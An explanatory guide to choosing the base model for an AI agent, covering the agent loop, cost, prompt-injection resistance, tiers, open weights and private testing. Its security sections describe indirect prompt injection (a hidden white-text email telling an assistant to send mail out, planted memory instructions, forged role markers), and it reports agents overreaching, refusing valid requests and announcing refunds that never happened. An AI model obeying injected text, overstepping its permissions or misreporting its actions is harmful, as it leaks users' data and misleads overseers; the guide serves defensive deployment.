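# Choosing a base model for an AI agent: security, cost and fitness for the task

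## What the base model does in an agent, and what the choice changes

An AI agent is a language model running inside software that calls it repeatedly, gives it tools such as a search function or an email account, and carries out the actions it requests. The term has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) uses a broad definition: a system that pursues a user's goals using external tools. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adds that an agent differs from a chatbot or a scripted program because the model chooses the next step itself, looks at the result and chooses again.

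The language model that makes these decisions is the agent's base model, or backbone. Everything around it (prompts, tools, memory, the control loop, permissions) is the scaffold, which many engineers call the harness. Here, "base model" means the finished model that a deployer puts into an agent. The term also has an older meaning in machine learning, where it refers to a network that has learned to continue text but has not been further trained to answer people. Given the question "What is 1+1?", such a network might well continue with "What is 2+2?".

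Whoever deploys an agent has to choose its base model, and could reasonably default to the most capable one, the most secure one or the cheapest one that does the job. To judge between these defaults, they need to know which parts of an agent's behaviour come from the model.

### One task, followed through the loop

Suppose a furniture shop has connected an assistant to its email account and given it two tools. One searches the mailbox and returns the messages it finds, and the other sends a reply, given a recipient and a text. The shop's manager asks the assistant to answer the timber supplier's question.

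Before the first call to the model, the scaffold assembles the context, which is the complete text the model will receive. The context contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of the two tools and the manager's request. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) describes how the model then generates a response. The server cuts the text into tokens, which are short pieces of text, each with a number. The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The server appends a likely token to the text and runs the model again. A 200-token response takes 200 runs.

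This time the model outputs a tool call, a structured piece of text that names the search tool and the sender to look for. The scaffold reads the call, runs the search, and appends both the call and its result to the context, so the model never accesses the mailbox directly. The result is the supplier's email, which asks where to deliver an order and asks the shop to quote the order number.

On the second pass the scaffold sends everything again, with the email added at the end. The model outputs another search, this time for the order confirmation, and the scaffold appends the message that the search finds. On the third pass the context contains the request, the supplier's question and the confirmation with its number and address, and the model outputs a call to the reply tool. The scaffold sends the reply, which nobody can take back, and appends a note that the sending succeeded. On the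 last pass the model outputs a sentence for the manager and no tool call, so the loop ends.

Commercial products run the same cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and notes that each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. This repetition is necessary because the model retains nothing between calls. Its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, do not change in use, and the usual interfaces do not store the conversation either. Anthropic's developer documentation, for example, describes its main interface as stateless by default, so the client sends the full history with every request. OpenAI's interface can refer back to an earlier response, but Codex does not use that option, partly to accommodate customers who do not allow OpenAI to keep their data.

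Each call processes the whole context again, so the cost of input grows faster than the number of calls. Suppose the shop's first context is 2,000 tokens long and each pass adds 500. Four calls then process 11,000 tokens of input in total, and forty calls process 470,000, about 43 times as much for ten times the calls. Providers reduce this cost by reusing computation for the part of the prompt that has not changed. The context window limits how many tokens one call can handle, and when a conversation nears that limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. The context may therefore be shorter than the whole history in a long task, but anything in it can influence the next action, whoever wrote it.

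### What belongs to the model and what to the scaffold

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) separates the base model from the scaffold to study how the choice of model affects an agent's security. It represents the model as a function *m* from contexts to outputs, and the scaffold as four processing functions, *f* = (*f*_in, *f*_proc, *f*_stop, *f*_out).

| Part | Takes | Returns | In the email assistant |
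|---|---|---|---|
| *m*, the base model | the current context | text, a tool call or both | produces the search terms and the wording of the reply |
| *f*_in, input processor | the user's request | the first context | joins the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the manager's request |
| *f*_proc, processing function | the output, the context and the step number | the next context | runs the search or sends the reply, then appends the result |
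| *f*_stop, stopping condition | the output and the step number | 1 to stop, 0 to go on | ends the loop when an output has no tool call, or at a step limit |
| *f*_out, response processor | the last output | the response | shows the manager the closing sentence |

The agent turns a request *I* into the first context, *C*₁ = *f*_in(*I*). At each step *t*, the model *m* takes the current context and produces an output, *O*ₜ = *m*(*C*ₜ). If *f*_stop(*O*ₜ, *t*) = 1, the agent returns *f*_out(*O*ₜ). Otherwise, the scaffold builds the next context, *C*ₜ₊₁ = *f*_proc(*O*ₜ, *C*ₜ, *t*), and calls the model again.

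Choosing a different base model replaces *m* and keeps *f*. In the shop, *m* determines what to search for, whether the supplier's email is enough to go on and what the reply says. The scaffold determines which folders the search covers, whether a reply goes out at once or waits for the manager's approval, and how many steps the agent may take. If the model outputs a call to delete the mailbox and the scaffold offers no such tool, the call has no effect. Bazinska and colleagues leave limits on the allowed actions out of their analysis but acknowledge that they matter a great deal for the security of a real agent.

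*m* and *f* are harder to separate in a product than in the notation. A call to a commercial model usually also passes through the provider's safeguards (classifiers, filters and monitors that run in addition to the model), and a deployer can add more. A test through the provider's interface therefore measures the model and safeguards together, and either may be responsible for a blocked attack. Changing *m* can also change *f*. Codex, for instance, comes with different instructions for different models, so switching models also changes the opening prompt. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, concludes that capability belongs to the pair of model and scaffold. The notation is still useful because it specifies what a deployer is comparing when two models run in the same scaffold.

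### Why an email can steer the agent

Now suppose the supplier's email also contains an instruction for the assistant, in white text on a white background, to send the last ten messages in the mailbox to an outside address. After the first search, that instruction is in the context along with the manager's request. If the model responds with tool calls that follow the instruction, the scaffold carries them out.

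This is an indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a file. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent, only a way to add text to something it will read. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the system as its user.

The weakness comes from how the context is built. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) expresses this as *F*(*p* ‖ *d*), where *F* is the model, *p* is the developer's prompt, *d* is the outside data, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The outside data can contain instructions of its own.

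Security engineers have met this confusion before in SQL injection, where an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Parameterised queries fixed that by setting the command's structure before the visitor's input arrives, so the database can only treat the input as a value. This works because SQL has a grammar that a parser can use to tell code from data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that natural language has no such grammar. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes the problem to next-token prediction, which does not separate "instruction" from "data". He thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed the way SQL injection was.

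Providers label each part of the context with a role, such as system, user or tool, and train models to give some roles more authority than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether those labels determine how models represent text internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise, from the model's internal activity, which label a passage carried. Then they labelled text written by real users as tool output. The text's style outweighed its label in all four models they examined, with the classifier still giving a 76–88% probability that the text came from a user and at most 20% that it came from a tool.

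The measure also correlated with attack success. Across 1,000 single attempts to make an agent send out a secret file, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the injected command registered least as user text and 70% when it registered most. This explains why a correct label can still fail to protect the agent. The models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the largest commercial ones.

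Other researchers reach compatible conclusions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful practices that do not create a hard security boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats separating instructions from data as an open research problem that may have no solution. The preprint *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) makes the strongest claim, offering a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same space with no enforced separation between them. Even if the proof holds, it does not establish how rare successful attacks can become, which is the rate a deployer compares between models.

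A model that ignored every instruction in an email would not solve the problem either, because the manager wants the assistant to act on some instructions from outsiders, such as the supplier's request to quote the order number. Whether an instruction is legitimate depends on who sent it, what the user asked for and what the action would do. An agent is useful because it follows instructions in ordinary language, and attackers exploit the same ability. Bazinska and colleagues therefore call these vulnerabilities "insecure features rather than bugs". The choice of model can make the attack on the shop less likely to work, but limits on what the assistant may send, and to whom, belong in the scaffold.

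### Model tier and reasoning effort

Providers sell models in tiers, from small and cheap to large and expensive. Anthropic's *Effort* lists Claude Haiku 5.5 for high-volume work such as sorting and extracting, Sonnet 5.5 for a balance of speed and intelligence, Opus 5.5 for long coding and office tasks, and Fable 5.2 for the most demanding reasoning. Changing tiers replaces one set of fixed weights with another.

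Many models also have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much thinking text the model generates before it answers or acts. Anthropic's version has five levels, from low to max, and affects every token of output, so a lower level also means fewer and terser tool calls. The documentation describes it as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", meaning that the model will still think more about a hard problem than an easy one at the same level. The default is medium for Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and high for the other models.

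The effort setting could determine whether the shop's assistant gives the right reply. Anthropic warns that in long agent prompts Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check at low effort. If the assistant skipped the second search, it would have no order number to quote. A deployer is therefore choosing an effort level and a provider's safeguards as well as a model.

### Four things the choice changes

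A new base model changes the agent's task success, its cost, its resistance to attackers and its behaviour when there are no attackers. In the shop, task success is the share of the manager's requests that end in a correct reply. Cost is what the shop spends for each correct reply, including failed attempts and the time someone takes to check them. Resistance to attackers is how rarely a hidden line gets the assistant to send messages out. Behaviour without attackers is what the assistant does when every email is honest, and in particular whether it overreaches, meaning that it goes beyond its instructions or permissions. For example, an assistant would have overreached if it answered the timber supplier and then cancelled a late order from someone else without being asked.

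There is no strong reason to expect one model to come out ahead on all four. On success and cost, for example, Hallie argues that a small and a large model both get routine work right and the large one costs more, while on hard work the small model can take so many steps that the large one ends up cheaper. This is a vendor's account, with curves drawn for illustration, but the reasoning is sound, because a model with a lower price per token can need more tokens to finish a task.

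The ability to follow instructions helps a model succeed at its task, but it can either strengthen or weaken the model's resistance to attack. A model that follows instructions more faithfully serves the manager better, but it also serves the attacker better whenever it mistakes the attacker's text for the manager's. A model that is better at working out from context who wants what should be harder to fool. Bazinska and colleagues found that more capable models were generally more secure, though the two most capable of the 34 they tested ranked only 8th and 14th for security. A high success rate on ordinary email may be a poor guide to how a model handles a message that an attacker has designed to make it fail.

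Resistance to hijacking can also make a model less useful. Ye and colleagues argue that a model which has learned to treat certain patterns as suspect, such as requests to upload a file, will do the same when they come from its own user. Such an assistant might be very hard to hijack but also refuse to send the supplier an order number when its user asks.

Overreach needs separate attention because a test with hostile emails can miss it. Suppose the order confirmation is not in the mailbox. One model reports that it cannot find the confirmation. A more persistent one might look through the accountant's correspondence, or infer an address from an old invoice and send that. Both actions come from the same persistence that helps a model finish difficult tasks. Anthropic describes the balance as unsolved, because an agent that stops at every doubt gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful,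 while one that always continues risks misreading what the user wanted.

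## Setting requirements and drawing up a shortlist

Agents differ in how much task success, cost, resistance to attack and overreach matter. A deployer can work out how much each one matters before looking at any model, by describing what the agent will do, what it can reach and who can reach it. The description rules out some models and shows which tests the others have to pass.

### Describing the deployment

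The description begins with the task and its error tolerance, meaning how many mistakes of each kind the deployer can accept. An error rate needs to be stated with the volume of work. At 1%, an agent that labels 50,000 documents a night mislabels 500 of them, and one that serves 2,000 customers a day fails 20.

Next, the deployer lists everyone who can put text in front of the agent, including anyone who wrote something it reads. Memory makes the list longer, because text from last month can still influence the agent today. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives an example in which an attacker plants two instructions in an agent's memory. The first is to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing a financial report, and the second is to export any such collection to an external backup. Each instruction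 looks harmless on its own, but an agent that follows both will leak the financial data.

The deployer then lists which private data the agent can reach and what it can change or send. The Frontier Model Forum recommends checking for what practitioners call the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker needs all three to steal data through an agent, so removing one blocks the theft. The furniture shop could do this by letting its assistant reply only to approved addresses. However, the trifecta covers only data theft, and an agent that pays out money can cause a loss without revealing anything.

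A mistake does more harm when nobody can undo it. IMDA suggests letting agents complete low-risk work alone and requiring a person's approval for financial transactions, running code in production, deleting critical data and sending messages on the organisation's behalf. It also expects stronger safeguards in higher-risk settings than in a developer's experiment. The requirements also include speed and volume. A model that takes a minute to answer is too slow for live chat but fine for a nightly batch.

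The table describes three invented agents.

| | Document classifier | Refund agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | gives each internal document one of 20 labels | answers a retailer's customers and issues refunds of up to £200 | fixes bugs in a company's private code, installs packages and reads documentation online |
| Error tolerance | up to 1% wrong labels | a few clumsy answers, very few wrong refunds | many failed attempts, since tests and a reviewer catch most of them, but no leaked secrets |
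| Who can put text in front of it | staff, and outsiders whose letters and contracts are on file | anyone who opens a chat | developers, and anyone who writes a package, web page or bug report it reads |
| Private data | contracts and personnel files | customers' orders and addresses | source code and access keys |
| What it can change or send | one label per document | refunds, and messages to the customer in the chat | files in its workspace, and anything at all over the network |
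| Can someone undo it? | yes | rarely, once the money has gone | code changes yes, leaks no |
| Speed and volume | 50,000 documents a night, nobody waiting | 2,000 conversations a day, replies within seconds | 30 tasks a day, minutes to hours each |

A hidden instruction in a contract can make the classifier mislabel a document, but the scaffold gives the classifier no way to do anything worse. A wrong label would do more harm if the company used the labels to decide who may open a file. The refund agent faces attackers who talk to it directly, some of whom will pretend to be someone else. The coding agent has the whole trifecta (access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out), and it can also run commands.

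### Competing default rules

OpenClaw, the subject of the IMDA study, is an open-source platform for personal assistants that people instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp. *Prompt injection*, a page in its documentation, tells users to choose a model of the latest generation and best tier for any bot that can run tools or touch files or networks, and to keep weaker tiers away from untrusted inboxes. It accepts smaller models for chat-only assistants with trusted input and no tools. If a smaller model must have tools, it recommends making them read-only and running the agent in a sandbox.

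OpenClaw cites a public contest with 272,000 attacks on agents. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% against Haiku 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among the Claude models, the higher tiers resisted attacks better.

The rule fits the same figures poorly when a deployer compares providers. Haiku was Anthropic's smallest tier, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was near the top of Google's range. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, scores Gemini 2.5 Pro slightly higher on its Capabilities Index, an aggregate of benchmark results, at 147 against 143 with overlapping margins of error. Yet attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded more than six times as often as attacks on Haiku. The contest results support buying a higher tier from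 the same provider, but give little reason to choose one provider's best tier over another's small one. All four models date from 2025, so only the pattern is still useful.

If security is the reason, the more direct rule is to choose the model that resists attack best. A hijacked agent can do whatever its permissions allow, so the possible loss has little to do with how well the model writes code. This argument is good for the coding agent but poor for the classifier, where an attacker has almost nothing to gain and the company would be paying for resistance it hardly needs. The rule also depends on rankings that may not last. OpenClaw warns that attackers who adapt to state-of-the-art defences have beaten them more than 80% of the time, and it keeps approvals, sandboxes and allowlists for anything a user could not risk losing.

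The third rule is to take the cheapest model that passes a test of the task. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from NVIDIA, makes the fullest case for this rule. It calls a model small if it runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user, which in 2025 meant most models under 10 billion parameters. The paper argues that an agent uses only a narrow part of what a large model can do, because the agent's prompts are fixed and its scaffold breaks big problems into simple steps. Most steps need output in one exact format, and a company can train a small model to produce it with a few hours of computing. Serving a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. The company can also train the next small model on logs of the agent's calls.

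Belcak and colleagues argue that fine-tuning or extra thinking time can bring a small model up to the required standard, and that a well-divided task requires little broad understanding. This is their reply to the objection that a larger model of the same generation will always understand language better. They are less confident about running costs, and concede that a provider with many customers can keep its machines busier than a company with one specialised model. They estimate that small models could handle 60%, 40% and 70% of the calls in three open-source agents, but they did not replace the larger models and measure the result. NVIDIA offers open models and software for building such agents, so it stands to gain if others accept the argument.

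*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested the claim on 30 tasks of increasing difficulty. It compared 16 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with OpenAI's GPT-5. The best of the 16, Gemma 4 26B, has 26 billion parameters, well above Belcak and colleagues' limit.

| Kind of task | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| following instructions, no tools | 100% | 80% |
| one tool call | 100% | 98% |
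| two calls in sequence | 73% | 82% |
| choosing a step from an earlier result | 53% | 51% |
| combining conflicting sources | 40% | 42% |
| long planning under constraints | 0% | 10% |
| all tasks | 60% | 60% |

The first row accounts for much of the overall tie. All of GPT-5's failures there came from one summary task, where it used wording that the keyword checker did not recognise. Karmakar and Chatterjee count this as a real failure because smaller models passed, but the cause could also be strict marking. Without that row, GPT-5 leads by about 57% to 53%. The samples in the three middle rows were too small to establish that the models are equivalent. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, so a deployer cannot use the comparison to judge how far small models trail today's flagships.

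The results still help with the three agents. The classifier's work resembles the first row, where a model with 4 billion parameters reliably cleared 80%. The classifier needs 99%, so the company still has to run its own test. The refund agent looks up an order and decides what to do from the result. This resembles the fourth row, where no open-weight model reliably reached 60%. The cheapest model per success can also be unreliable. A model with 3 billion parameters cost 71 times less than GPT-5 per passed task but failed 60% of its attempts.

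Advocates of small models accept part of this. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends small models by default and large ones for the hardest cases, such as long documents and safety-critical judgement. *AgenticQwen* (2026), which introduces a family of small models trained for tool use, acknowledges that they still struggle with very open-ended work and long contexts. A coding agent with network access could spend much of its time on such cases.

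Security is a bigger gap in the argument. Belcak and colleagues' criteria for choosing a small model cover its abilities, benchmark scores, licence and hardware needs, but not its resistance to hijacking. *CapLite* (2026) reports tests of four defences on 15 open-weight models of 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. The defences relied on the agent's own model to write their rules or plans, and they inherited its mistakes across the whole range of sizes. Attacks got through when the model decided what to allow, and the agent failed its task when the model decided what to run. A company that picks a small model for an exposed agent therefore needs protection that does not depend on that model's decisions.

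A fourth rule is to choose by use case. Ross (2026), in *Why enterprises can’t afford to standardize on one AI model*, sorts a software team's work by what matters most for each task. Suggesting code as someone types needs an answer in under a second, architectural planning justifies an expensive model, and updating dependencies across hundreds of repositories has to be cheap. He argues that no single model can be best at all three. Ross works for GitLab, which sells a platform for managing such choices, but his point doesn't depend on the platform. His categories cover only speed, quality and cost, so two jobs in the same category may differ greatly in what an attacker could do with them. Adding the deployment description fixes that. The classifier then gets a cheap model and the coding agent a strong one that resists attack, while the refund agent remains the hard case because it is exposed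 to the public and sensitive to price and delay.

### Constraints that remove candidates early

A team can rule out some models before testing, most often because of limits on where its data may go. With a hosted model, the agent's context goes to the provider, and IMDA warns that users may not realise this includes the files and emails the agent has opened. In correspondence about NVIDIA's small-model paper, one reader wrote that many financial institutions cannot use outside models at all because of personal data and bank secrecy.

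Data retention rules differ by provider and by tier. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep all prompts and responses for its Mythos and Fable models for 30 days, to help it detect cyberattacks. After customers objected, Anthropic offered an alternative. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that from November customers can store the data in their own cloud and hold the encryption keys, while Anthropic's software periodically scans it for signs of an attack. The data must still be kept for 30 days, so a company that is not allowed to store prompts anywhere has to drop these models from its shortlist. OpenAI offers eligible customers zero retention on its most advanced models.

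Access limits rule out other candidates. Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations doing security or biomedical research apply for Mythos, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Even approved applicants may not have full access. The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes tiers of approval that determine which security uses are allowed.

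Deployers can also lose access to a model. In June 2026 the US government blocked an earlier version, Mythos 5, over national security concerns. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early testers, including Cisco, kept a preview version while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access. About a week later the government restored access for more than 100 companies and institutions, according to *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (The Business Times, 2026). A deployer outside the United States has good reason to keep a second candidate ready.

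For open-weight models, the licence also matters. Epoch AI marks some as unrestricted and others as restricted in use, and the label can change within a family. Kimi K2 Thinking has restrictions, for example, but its successor Kimi K2.5 does not, so the deployer has to read the licence of the exact version.

Finally, the deployer should check whether the provider publishes results on attacks against agents. A model without published results isn't necessarily insecure, but the deployer will have to test it. Independent assessments can help if they measure resistance to these attacks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release. That judgement covers how well the model carries out security tasks, not how easily an email could hijack it.

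### Hosted models and open weights

A company that must keep its data in-house cannot use the newest flagship models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight major releases that month from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, none of which are available to download.

Choosing an open-weight model sacrifices less capability than it used to. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag varies by subject. In cyber capabilities, it was six to seven months as of October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had earlier measured four to seven. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost half, so the overall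 lag may be longer than four months.

A model four months behind the frontier is still good enough for a lot of work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the same coding and agent tasks as the leading closed models. Ross claims that open-source models "cannot handle agentic workflows", but the later assessment is more convincing because both models came out after Ross wrote. These leading open models are much too large for a laptop. In August 2025, Epoch estimated that models that fit on a consumer graphics card were up to a year behind the frontier.

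Self-hosting keeps the data inside the company and lets it fine-tune the model for its own task. The company also keeps access to the weights on its own disk if a government orders a provider to cut off service or the provider retires the model. Whether self-hosting saves money depends on how busy the machine is. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's tests, Gemma 4 26B took 16.1 seconds per passed task. On a rented processor at $2.50 an hour, each passed task costs 16.1 × 2.50 ÷ 3,600, or about $0.011, against $0.033 for GPT-5. This calculation counts only the seconds in use. If the processor handles one request at a time and stands idle for two-thirds of the day, the cost per task triples, which eliminates the saving. The classifier's 50,000 documents could keep a machine busy all night, but the coding agent's 30 tasks a day might not. The company also has to pay people to run the system, a cost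 that Belcak and colleagues admit such calculations often omit.

The company takes on some of the provider's security work too. The server uses special markers to label the roles in a context. OpenClaw warns that some self-hosted servers also accept these markers when somebody has typed them into an email or web page, so an attacker can forge the start of a system message inside content that the agent reads. OpenAI and Anthropic remove such strings from requests, and OpenClaw removes the common ones. A company that builds its own scaffold on open weights has to remove them too.

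The weights also come without the provider's safeguards, which might have caught an attack the model missed. A company must build that outside layer itself or do without it. Press coverage of open models tends to stress a different problem, that users can remove the guardrails, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out. That matters for public safety, but a company has little reason to disable protections on its own agent. Provider safeguards also sometimes block legitimate work. Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2 triggers about 55% fewer such blocks than Fable 5.1, so some remain, and a coding agent that repairs security flaws is likely to run into them.

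Renting an open-weight model from a third-party host spares a company from running its own hardware, but means sending data outside the company again. The host may also run the model badly enough to lower its scores, a problem that *How far behind are open models* raises about benchmark results. A company that rents should test the model on the host it plans to use.

### Three shortlists

A shortlist of three to five models is small enough to test properly. It should include a candidate for each default rule that could plausibly apply, or the tests cannot show which rule was right for the agent.

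If the company using the classifier does not allow personnel files to leave its network, it cannot use any hosted model. It could test two open-weight models under 10 billion parameters and one of about 26 billion to see whether the extra size reduces errors. While the agent can only write labels, the company need not exclude a model for weak results on prompt injection.

The refund agent can use a hosted model as long as the model answers within seconds. Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 are reasonable candidates, with GPT-6.2 Sol as a mid-priced alternative from another provider and Opus 5.5 at low effort to represent the stronger tiers. The retailer should drop any model that has no published test results on agent attacks, unless it is prepared to run those tests itself.

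For the coding agent, the list could start with Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Including Opus 5.5 would test whether a lower tier is enough, and GLM-5.3 would be a fallback if the company lost access to the others. Mythos 5.2 can stay off the list, since ordinary bug-fixing does not need its restricted abilities. If the company cannot store prompts containing its source code for 30 days, even in its own cloud, Fable must come off the list too.

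## Testing whether a model is fit for the task

After drawing up a shortlist, the deployer still has to find out which candidates can do the job. The benchmark scores that providers publish for every new model are good enough to exclude one that is far behind, but they are a poor way to choose between models a few points apart.

### Why public rankings only produce a shortlist

SWE-bench Pro is a set of programming tasks from the histories of real software projects. For each task, a model has to write a change that passes hidden tests. In eight months the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark to other developers but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, after an audit found many of the tasks broken. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from OpenAI, describes the audit. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious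 tasks. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, so they rejected code that worked. Some descriptions left out a requirement or misled the model about the correct behaviour. Other tests checked too little and passed unfinished work. These faults can therefore raise or lower a score. A model that scores 80.3% when 30% of the tasks are broken must have passed some of the broken ones, because only 70% are sound. A three-point lead on such a benchmark is very weak evidence that one model is better than another.

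When a benchmark's problems and solutions are public, they can also end up in models' training data. A model that has seen a solution may reproduce it without being able to solve a similar problem. This was one reason OpenAI stopped using an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as "increasingly contaminated".

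Even a sound benchmark averages over tasks that a particular agent may never do, so the model with the highest score may not be the best one for that agent. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 507 office tasks in five simulated businesses, with 20 runs of each task. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate, at 66.5%, but it succeeded on 50% of travel booking runs, compared with 68% for GPT-5.4. In retail, the refund agent's field, the open-weight Kimi K3 came first with 82%, but Opus 5 scored 81%, and a difference that small could be due to chance.

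### Building a private test

In a private test, the deployer runs the shortlisted models on its own cases and in its own scaffold. The retailer with the refund agent could take its cases from past customer conversations. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, which a team can find in its bug tracker and support queue. These tasks are good for finding weaknesses, but they are harder than ordinary work, so the success rate on them will not match the rate in daily use. The retailer needs a random sample of conversations to estimate the daily rate.

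Rare but expensive situations, such as somebody claiming another customer's order, will hardly appear in a random sample, so the retailer should add some deliberately and report their results separately. It should also include requests that the agent ought to refuse, because otherwise a model that pays everyone will score perfectly. While adjusting its prompts, the team should hold back part of the sample for the final comparison, because prompts will do better on the cases they were tuned on than on new ones.

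Someone has to write down the correct result for each case. Anthropic suggests that two experts working separately should reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passed. A reference solution that passes all the checks proves the task is possible. If a strong model fails a case every time over many runs, the case is more likely to be faulty than the model.

Each test should define the correct result as a final state of the system. For a refund, the payment records should contain one new refund, for the right order and the right amount, and nothing else should have changed. The agent's closing message is poor evidence that this happened. Li and colleagues graded runs by comparing the final database with the expected one, then analyzed 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 81% of these failures, the agent had used a tool that changes records and then ended the conversation normally, so a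 grader that checked only for those signs would have passed it. In 43% of the failures, the agent left unwanted changes in the database.

Checking the final state also gives credit for any legitimate way of reaching the right result. It misses some faults, such as a reply that reveals confidential information, so a person or another model has to read the replies where that matters. People should also read a sample of the full transcripts, because a test can fail a model that found a good solution. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that Opus 4.5 failed because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer.

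Every candidate needs the same tools, starting data and scaffold, since the scaffold can change the scores. The system also has to reset between runs so that one run cannot affect the next. Settings that look neutral may favour one model. Li and colleagues ran the commercial models at medium reasoning effort and generally limited each response to 4,096 tokens, which could have lowered the scores of models that reason at length. A deployer should test with the settings it plans to use.

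Testing a chat agent also requires a customer for it to talk to, and Li and colleagues used a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, for that role. They gave it a few facts about each task and told it not to invent anything. Two larger models later audited 19,390 of its messages and flagged 6% for unsupported claims, although human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they checked. The flagged share was under 2% in conversations with Opus 5 and 10% in those with GPT-5.4, so the simulated customer's errors may make the test harder for one candidate than for another. The simulated customer was also patient and had one fixed goal. Real customers misremember order numbers and change their minds, so the retailer may well see a lower success rate after launch.

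Finally, the team should record how each attempt failed. Huang, Malwe and Wang (2026), in *When Agents Fail to Act*, sorted the failures of invoice-processing agents into twelve types by recording four errors separately for document reading, database queries and database updates. The four errors were no valid tool call, wrong arguments, an error returned by the tool, and a result that derailed the rest of the task. They also read 200 cases in which small models made no valid call. In about 68% of them, the model wrote an answer in prose when it should have used a tool, and in the rest it tried to use one but got the name or format wrong. A scaffold can reject a malformed call and ask for another, but it is harder to catch a model that states a payment amount without having looked it up.

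For the refund agent, useful failure types would be paying the wrong amount, refusing a valid claim, passing an easy case to a person, and announcing a refund that never happened. Some of these failures do much more harm than others, and models with similar success rates can fail in different ways. Li and colleagues classified 8.3% of GPT-5.4's failures as wrong updates to the records, against 2.0% for Opus 5, though the two models succeed about equally often. Both figures are probably too low, because they put runs with an unresolved tool error in a different category, even if those runs also damaged the records. A deployer can avoid this undercount by recording, for every failure, whether the agent changed anything it should not have.

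### Consistency over repeated runs

The server picks each token partly at random, so the same agent can pass a case today and fail it tomorrow. Researchers use two measures for this. Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^*k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*  and  pass^*k* = *p*^*k*.

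A model that succeeds on 90% of attempts will succeed eight times in a row only about 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). To have a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, it would need to succeed on 98.7% of attempts.

Pass@*k* matters when something can check the attempts and discard the bad ones. The coding agent can try a repair several times and keep the version that passes the tests. The refund agent cannot, because the money is gone after a wrong refund, so the retailer cares about pass^*k*.

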